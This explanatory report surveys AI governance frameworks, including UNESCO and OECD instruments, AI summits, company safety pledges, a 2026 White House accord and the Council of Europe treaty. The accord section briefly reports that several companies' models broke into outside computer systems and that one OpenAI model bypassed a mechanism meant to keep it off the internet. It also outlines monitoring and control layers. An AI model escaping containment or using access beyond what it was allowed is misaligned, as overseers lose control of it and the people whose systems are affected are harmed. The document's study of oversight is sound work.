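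The ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system, such as software that an education ministry wants to use to allocate school places. The assessment would cover the software's benefits, its risks to children's rights, especially those of disadvantaged groups, and its effects on staff and the environment. It should also let citizens take part. If the software placed fewer children from poor districts in good schools, the ministry would need a plan to prevent this, but UNESCO does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Where values conflict, UNESCO recommends a "contextual assessment" that respects human rights and proportionality.

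The clearest position in UNESCO's AI ethics Recommendation is that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) welcomed the language on mass surveillance, which the EU's draft AI Act lacked at the time. The Recommendation defines neither practice. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the 193 member states included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. Those governments could endorse the sentence and still describe their own surveillance as ordinary policing. UNESCO follows up mainly by asking members to report regularly on their progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

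The United States did not take part in the adoption because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, it is still a member. Leaving UNESCO won't affect its adherence to the OECD Recommendation.

### From principles to steps for companies

Principles addressed to governments leave companies unsure what to do day to day. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, released in February 2026 at the summit in New Delhi, tries to fill this gap. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU backed it. It applies the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises, which are voluntary standards on matters such as human rights, labour and the environment.

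Due diligence here means the process by which a company finds and deals with the harm it may do. The guidance has six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide or co-operate in a remedy where appropriate.

The steps apply to suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital, to developers and operators of AI systems, and to companies that use AI. They therefore cover a bank that lends to a chatbot developer and a supermarket that screens job applicants with AI.

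How much a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. The OECD illustrates three kinds of connection with invented companies:

- **Causing harm.** A developer trains a model on its customers' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaks the data. The developer should stop and remedy the harm.
- **Contributing to harm.** A developer sells software that monitors workers and can flag negative remarks about their employer. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for union busting, uses it to dismiss people who are organising a union. The developer should end its contribution, help to remedy the harm and press the buyer to change.
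- **Being directly linked to harm.** A company building a skin-cancer detector buys images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling graphic pictures. The company should use its influence over the supplier. If it keeps buying and does nothing, its link may turn into a contribution.

In a variation on the monitoring example, a university obtains the same software to study productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. The developer has not contributed to this harm, because the stated use was unlikely to cause it and the customer gave no sign of being high-risk. A developer therefore has a reason to check customers before selling to them.

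The OECD advises companies that can't deal with every risk at once to start with the most significant, judging each by its likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. This is more specific than NIST's definition of risk, but companies still set their own thresholds. The OECD also advises companies to stop development and deployment responsibly when severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is imminent, until they can manage the risk. Each company decides when this applies, as with the similar rule in the NIST AI RMF.

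The guidance has one advantage over the NIST AI RMF in that trade unions and affected communities can bring complaints to National Contact Points, offices maintained by governments that adhere to the guidelines for multinational enterprises. A contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot fine a company or award damages. The OECD also says that companies should not treat the guidance as a blueprint for complying with the law.

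*New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, calls the OECD's guidance useful but objects that it doesn't set out the many harms of AI or address governments as users and potential misusers. The OECD says it left out a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not become outdated. The criticism is somewhat harsh, because the guidance does list eight high-risk kinds of use, from weapons development to policing, and advises companies to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. But a fuller list of harms would have helped small companies without their own experts, and the OECD could have put one in an annex and updated it separately.

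### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

The summit declarations show more clearly how governments' priorities have changed.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Who declined | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No participating state | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China did not join the ministers' statement | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
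| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States and United Kingdom | Access, jobs, sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | No major AI power | Adoption, skills, development |

At Bletchley Park, states recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks but accepted no limits on the models. They also supported an international scientific report on AI safety, which has since appeared regularly.

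The ministers' statement in Seoul was the most specific of the summit texts. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. They mentioned models that could help people build chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The Paris statement concentrated on narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets, protecting workers and limiting AI's energy use, and contained no such thresholds. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government, by contrast, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

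In New Delhi, the emphasis moved further towards access and economic development. States backed a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, but made no binding commitments on advanced models. This change was reasonable for many of the countries that joined after Bletchley, because a government whose schools and clinics lack good AI may care more about getting it than about a threshold for models that only a few foreign companies can train. But the work on thresholds had still not produced anything that all the states concerned had adopted, while the models had become far more capable.

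### Is agreement bought with vagueness?

Critics often object that governments agree on all these texts only because the wording commits them to so little. Saudi Arabia, for example, adheres to the OECD Recommendation, whose second principle says that organisations that develop or run AI should respect democratic values. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy without an elected national legislature. If it could adhere without changing its political system, the phrase "democratic values" can't require much.

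The word "accountability" leaves governments nearly as much room for interpretation. Each of the three paragraphs under that principle includes a qualification about context, so a government can always argue that its context calls for less. South Korea and Japan, both adherents, have put the principle into practice quite differently.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, treats AI that significantly affects hiring as "high-impact". Article 34 requires companies to prepare a risk management plan for such AI, provide for human supervision and keep documents that show what they did. The responsible ministry can investigate and order corrections, and a company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government has promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

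The Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business advise companies to name a responsible person, make their decisions traceable and explain their practices to those affected. The advice is sensible and fairly detailed, but voluntary. A company that ignores it faces no penalty under the guidelines, although Japan's privacy and employment laws still apply.

Both governments can truthfully report that they have implemented the OECD's principle. But an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is better placed in South Korea, where a regulator can demand the records. The OECD's statistics can't show this difference well. By May 2023 governments had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in line with the principles, but a statute and a leaflet each count as one initiative. An index that the OECD launched in February 2026 measures progress more systematically, but it focuses on the five recommendations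 to governments, such as investment and skills, rather than on whether AI systems respect people's rights.

The summits complicate the objection, because vagueness didn't guarantee agreement. The Paris statement was vague, and Britain gave its lack of clarity as one reason for not signing. The Bletchley declaration was quite specific about the danger, and the United States and China both endorsed it. No summit text imposed an enforceable duty, which probably explains the agreement better than vague language does.

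Defenders of the principles reply that a shared vocabulary makes later rules compatible, even if the principles achieve little by themselves. The best evidence is the definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, and the South Korean statute uses similar terms, so a company that has worked out which of its products count as AI systems in one market has done most of that work for the other. The OECD's guidance also matches its six steps to provisions in other texts, and its table for the first step covers 18 frameworks and laws, including the NIST AI RMF, the Council of Europe's treaty and the G7's code for companies.

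Compatible definitions don't produce compatible duties. An OECD table lists Article 34 of the Korean act and the Japanese guidelines under the same step, but the OECD warns that the table does not show that the two are equivalent. The names of basic tasks also differ, so the OECD's glossary explains that "define", "identify", "map" and "scope" refer to broadly the same work. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal survey, expresses doubt that the Recommendation will be enough to stop national rules from diverging.

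The reply is therefore much more convincing about the scope of the rules than about their content. The company in the example can use one inventory of AI systems and one set of technical records in both countries. If it prepares those records to the Korean standard, they should also cover much of what the Japanese guidelines ask for. But a company that has done only the minimum in Japan may have no records to show a Korean inspector.

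## What have AI companies promised governments, and have they kept their promises?

Since 2023, AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish safety policies and, most recently, hire outside auditors. They have kept many of the promises that cost little or help to sell their products. Most companies have published too little for outsiders to judge whether they have kept several of the more important ones, including protection from theft. Companies face no penalty for breaking any of these pledges, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a central promise.

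| Pledge | Companies | Main content | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | No list of signatories | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary reports, which the OECD publishes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Risk thresholds and a published safety framework | Each company publishes its own framework |
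| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | A government task force, with first deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

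1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking (a practice called red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
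6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on safety tests;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

The promises covered fewer models than this list suggests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version applied only to models more powerful than all those already on the market, which included GPT-4. Read literally, it required nothing of a company whose next model was less powerful than GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

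The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

### How the companies scored

The White House did not set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. They then searched what the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met. They ignored leaks and press reports.

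The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The other nine companies scored between 37 and 53 percent.

Some of the indicators show which promises companies found easiest to document.

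| Indicator | Companies that met it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks listed | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
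| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

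Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) met two of the three indicators. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure is consistent with eleven zeros. The next-lowest result that Wang and colleagues single out is 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is surprising because companies that offer such rewards have good reason to advertise them.

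The commitment to identify AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92 percent, but the researchers gave full marks to companies that make no such content. The eight companies that do make it averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

### What the scores can and cannot show

A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero for security if it never wrote about it, and it might have good reason not to, since a detailed description could help a thief. However, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

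The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step and didn't subtract points for conduct that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All indicators also count equally, so a company loses as much for having no programme against insider threats as for not supporting public education about AI, although stolen model weights could do far more damage.

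Much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. That is fairly modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time, although Wang and colleagues call it substantial. Higher agreement is hard to reach when the promise is to "advance privacy", because almost any company can point to something that fits.

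The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's existing business fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for everyone else. Membership helped directly with only one indicator, worth about 3 points. The forum may have helped its members in other ways, but they are also mostly large companies with staff to write safety documents.

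An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* gave similar results. In 2024 the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting. Because the two checks used methods with different weaknesses, their agreement makes the broad pattern more believable than any single company's score.

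### The Hiroshima code and its reports

In October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions overlap heavily with the White House commitments. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, publish reports on their models, secure the weights, label AI-generated content and invest in safety research. It also adds a few items, such as supporting technical standards and protecting personal data.

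Unlike the White House commitments, the code had no company signatories, so at first nobody could list who was following it. The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025 to deal with this. Organisations fill in a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

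These reports supply some of the public information that the 2023 commitments lacked. For example, a hospital choosing between two suppliers can compare how each describes its testing. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not inspect or grade their work, so the hospital would still not know whether either supplier tests its models as it claims. A company that has something to hide can also decline to take part.

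### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more specific about severe risks. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories came from several regions and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to follow these steps:

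1. Assess a model's severe risks before and during training, and before release.
2. Set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless someone reduced them.
3. Explain how it will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme case do not develop or deploy it at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide someone with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon. Before release, it has testers with that background try the task with and without the model. If the model helps them a lot, the company adds filters and has other testers try to get around them. If those testers succeed and the company can't fix the filters, it doesn't release the model.

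The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough. Under the text, it should consider the views of its home government and others, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. In Seoul, ministers planned shared thresholds that would have limited this freedom, but governments never adopted any.

By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, and the other eight were most of a year past the deadline. xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

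Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would accept, specified how capable a model would have to be for them to pause development, or searched systematically for risks nobody had thought of. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

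These figures aren't directly comparable with the better scores for the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised, whereas SaferAI compared companies' written plans with a demanding outside standard that the companies had never agreed to meet. A company could keep every Seoul promise and still score badly with SaferAI. The missing pause thresholds are more troubling, though, because thresholds were the main thing the companies promised in Seoul.

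At least one company has also been publicly accused of breaking a promise. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians wrote that Google DeepMind had violated the Seoul commitments by making its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google had labelled the March version experimental. It published a short report about three weeks after that release and a longer one later, and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text sets no exact deadline for such reports, and no one has the authority to settle the dispute.

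### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic made one of the strictest promises of any developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, even if other developers did not pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained this unilateral commitment.

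Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors continued. The company also said that tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by a well-funded government.

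Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics objected that a promise to stop is most needed when competitors don't stop. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds for action, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment causing alarm. Painter also took the change as evidence that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

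Anthropic reasonably argues that if five companies are building similar models and one stops, the other four can still cause a catastrophe. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company had hoped that its policy would encourage rivals to make similar promises and governments to turn them into law. Several rivals did publish policies, but no federal law followed, and by 2026 Anthropic had much more to lose by keeping the promise.

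The change is also somewhat at odds with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. These still include a promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case, with no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic could answer, correctly, that the Seoul text lets it set and revise its own thresholds.

Anthropic's case shows that a company can revoke a voluntary promise. It needed nobody's permission, and only its reputation suffered. Because both versions of the policy were public, critics could compare them and see exactly what the company had removed. If the promise had been private, they might never have known. Some US states now require large developers to publish their frameworks, but that requirement doesn't stop developers from weakening them.

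### The secret testing framework

The White House has a newer voluntary arrangement that outsiders can't examine at all. It comes from the June 2026 executive order on early access to advanced models, which gives the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models by the 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

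The White House would not disclose what was in its AI framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the text by 10 September, CBS News reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Around the beginning of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The text was apparently still secret in early December.

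Some secrecy is sensible. If the government published the exact hacking tasks, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. But the government could publish the rest, such as which models qualify, who tests them and what happens after a bad result. The secrecy also gives an advantage to large companies, which have seen the rules, because small developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that groups from both left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

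### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six executives signed the accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

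Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in the most detail:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways.
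2. **An internal checking team.** Its members verify that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent board committee.** Some of the company's directors oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

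For example, a company might test a new model on computers with no internet connection. This barrier is a control in the first layer. The internal team checks that the barrier holds and that engineers have closed a gap found last month. The auditor independently tries to get through it. If the auditor succeeds, the board committee hears about it directly rather than through the managers who want to release the model.

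The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts, and using an outside auditor goes beyond what the 2023 commitments required. But the accord doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be, and it doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's findings. It originally had no deadlines, and it has no penalties.

Several of the measures were also not new. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) points out that leading developers already had internal controls, and that these sometimes failed. The OpenAI model behind one of the summer's break-ins had bypassed a mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the internet. This makes the second and third layers more useful than they may seem, because a good auditor should catch controls that exist only on paper.

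Zuckerberg was the accord's main architect, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He circulated a draft before the meeting, and Huang helped to gather support. The people who would have to keep the promises therefore largely wrote them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed the accord, although both had signed the 2023 commitments and scored above average on them.

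Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means it isn't legally binding. Zuckerberg, like Amodei, called it "a start". The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but gives no date or condition for doing so.

Outside experts quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said that it aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing as models become more capable. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability,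 regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's objection is the hardest to answer, because the accord does nothing about the race, and a company that delays a model to fix a fault still loses customers to one that doesn't.

### What has happened under the accord since

To follow up, the government created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. Clayton and the National Cyber Director lead a working group on the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also plans a system through which companies would warn the government early about break-ins and other failures. Its leaders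 told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but at their first formal meeting they didn't discuss any new laws or rules that would let them punish it.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
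|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap with dates for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The last promise in the table is weaker than the others because each company promises only that it "will aim" to have its committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

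The accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has announced its roadmap. The accord does less well on the other points. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so a company could set low standards and meet them. Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, has the same list of tasks as OpenAI. The accord also sets no dates for the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, approve its own standards in January and hold its board meeting on the last day of that month, before the auditor had examined any models.

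## How do the frameworks differ in scope and legal force?

Only one of the seven main frameworks, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, is a legally binding treaty, and it is not yet in force. The other six are not binding by themselves, although an organisation can make some of them enforceable by writing them into a contract. The first table compares what the frameworks cover.

| Framework | Author | Addressee | Systems covered | Stages covered | Exclusions |
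|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | US technical agency | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | All AI | Design to retirement | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Organisations that provide or use AI | Those the organisation chooses to include | Design to retirement | Whatever the organisation leaves out |
| OECD Recommendation | OECD member states | Adherents, and organisations that develop or use AI | All AI | Planning to retirement | None |
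| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO member states | Governments, with guidance for companies | All AI, without a fixed definition | Research to end of use | None |
| Hiroshima code | G7 | Developers of advanced AI | The most advanced systems | Development to use | None |
| White House Accord | US government and six companies | The six companies | Frontier models | Training and deployment | None reported |
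| Framework Convention | Council of Europe, with other states | States that ratify it, and the EU | AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Design to retirement | Defence, national security, most research before release |

The second table compares their legal force.

| Framework | Legal status | Monitoring | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary guidance | None | None |
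| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Yearly audits, for certified organisations only | Loss of the certificate |
| OECD Recommendation | Political commitment | Reports by an OECD committee | Questions from other governments |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Political commitment | Reports by member states | Criticism |
| Hiroshima code | Voluntary code | Optional company reports, which the OECD publishes | None |
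| White House Accord | Public pledge | Outside auditors, board committees and a government task force | None stated |
| Framework Convention | Treaty, binding once in force | Reports to the other parties, and national oversight bodies | Breach of international law, but no fines |

### Five degrees of force

The frameworks with the least legal force are voluntary. An agency that uses the NIST AI RMF can apply ten of its subcategories one year and none the next, without telling anyone.

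A company that breaks a public pledge risks its reputation. If one of the accord's six signatories never hired an auditor, reporters would probably find out, but the company would face no penalty. Courts can't enforce the accord, although Trump compared it to "a constitution", Basu reports. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino, so they will write much of the missing detail themselves.

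A government that makes a political commitment promises other governments that it will pursue certain aims, and regular reports let them ask what it has done. Reporting can itself be a legal duty. UNESCO's constitution requires each member to submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year and later report on what it did. A member can therefore disregard UNESCO's position on social scoring without breaking the law, but it is still legally required to report.

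A contractual duty is enforceable in court. Suppose a city's contract for a chatbot requires the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the supplier loses the certificate, the city can cancel the contract or sue for its losses, depending on the terms. A resident who gets bad advice from the chatbot usually can't enforce that clause, because they aren't a party to the contract.

A treaty binds a state under international law, even under later governments that dislike it, until the state formally withdraws. Withdrawing from the Council of Europe's treaty takes a little over three months. In practice, a treaty isn't always stronger than a contract. A city can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a state that breaks this treaty faces only negotiations with the other parties unless they all agree on something stronger.

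### Why an OECD Recommendation does not bind

Article 5 of the OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, allows the organisation to take decisions, which "shall be binding on all the Members" unless otherwise provided, and to make recommendations, which the article does not describe as binding. The OECD's Recommendation on AI cites Article 5(b), the paragraph on recommendations, in its opening lines.

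The OECD's rules of procedure leave members to implement a recommendation "if they consider it opportune". Decisions are binding, but the OECD seldom uses them. Both normally need the agreement of all members, so the governments that adopted the Recommendation could have adopted a binding decision by the same procedure.

The OECD still expects adherents to do their best to carry out the Recommendation, but the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, not each adherent, must report on progress. In 2024 the committee reported that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained fully relevant, though parts needed updating. The committee consists largely of officials from the same governments, so its report is weak evidence that any particular country has kept its commitment.

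### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention in May 2024. It covers the whole life of an AI system and takes a risk-based approach, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes. In practice, a state can be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. The main duties of a state that joins are to:

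- keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations, and protect democratic institutions and the independence of courts from AI that could undermine them;
- apply seven principles, which are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation;
- make sure that people whose rights an AI system has violated have an effective remedy, including enough information to contest a decision and an authority to complain to;
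- have risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law assessed and reduced throughout a system's life, and consider whether to ban some uses;
- set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance;
- report to the other parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that.

The treaty's duties are binding but loosely worded. On reliability, for example, a state must take measures "as appropriate", which could include quality and security requirements, but the treaty sets no maximum error rate. A state can also choose between legislation, administrative measures and other means, so one state could pass a detailed statute while another mostly adapted its existing rules.

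#### Private companies

The treaty is stricter about public bodies than about companies. A state must apply it in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a ministry pays a company to check benefit claims, the treaty covers that work as if the ministry did it. For all other company activity, such as a bank's use of AI to assess loans, the state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

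Three signatories had made such declarations by October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, and notes that other EU laws may contribute. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. Norway's declaration therefore gives a bank's customers a clearer promise than Ukraine's does, although both states would comply with the treaty.

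#### Exemptions

The treaty leaves out three areas to different degrees:

- **National defence** is entirely outside its scope.
- **National security** is optional. A state doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its security interests, but these must still respect international law, including human rights law.
- **Research and development** is outside its scope until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory can train a model on its own computers without these duties, but a trial on real welfare applicants would probably bring them into play.

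Civil society groups objected to these gaps and to the lighter treatment of companies. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had contributed to the drafting, told Reuters in 2024 that the provisions were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them. She also called the different treatment of companies and public bodies a "double standard". The criticism is persuasive because companies build nearly all of the most capable models and secrecy makes security services' mistakes especially hard to discover.

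Negotiators replied that wider participation required this flexibility. The United States in particular had resisted a text that would automatically cover companies. All 46 member states, the EU and the eleven outside states took part in the drafting, and Data Phoenix also counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia, industry and other international organisations. Irish Tech News reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, called the result "a strong and balanced text" and hoped that ratifications would follow quickly.

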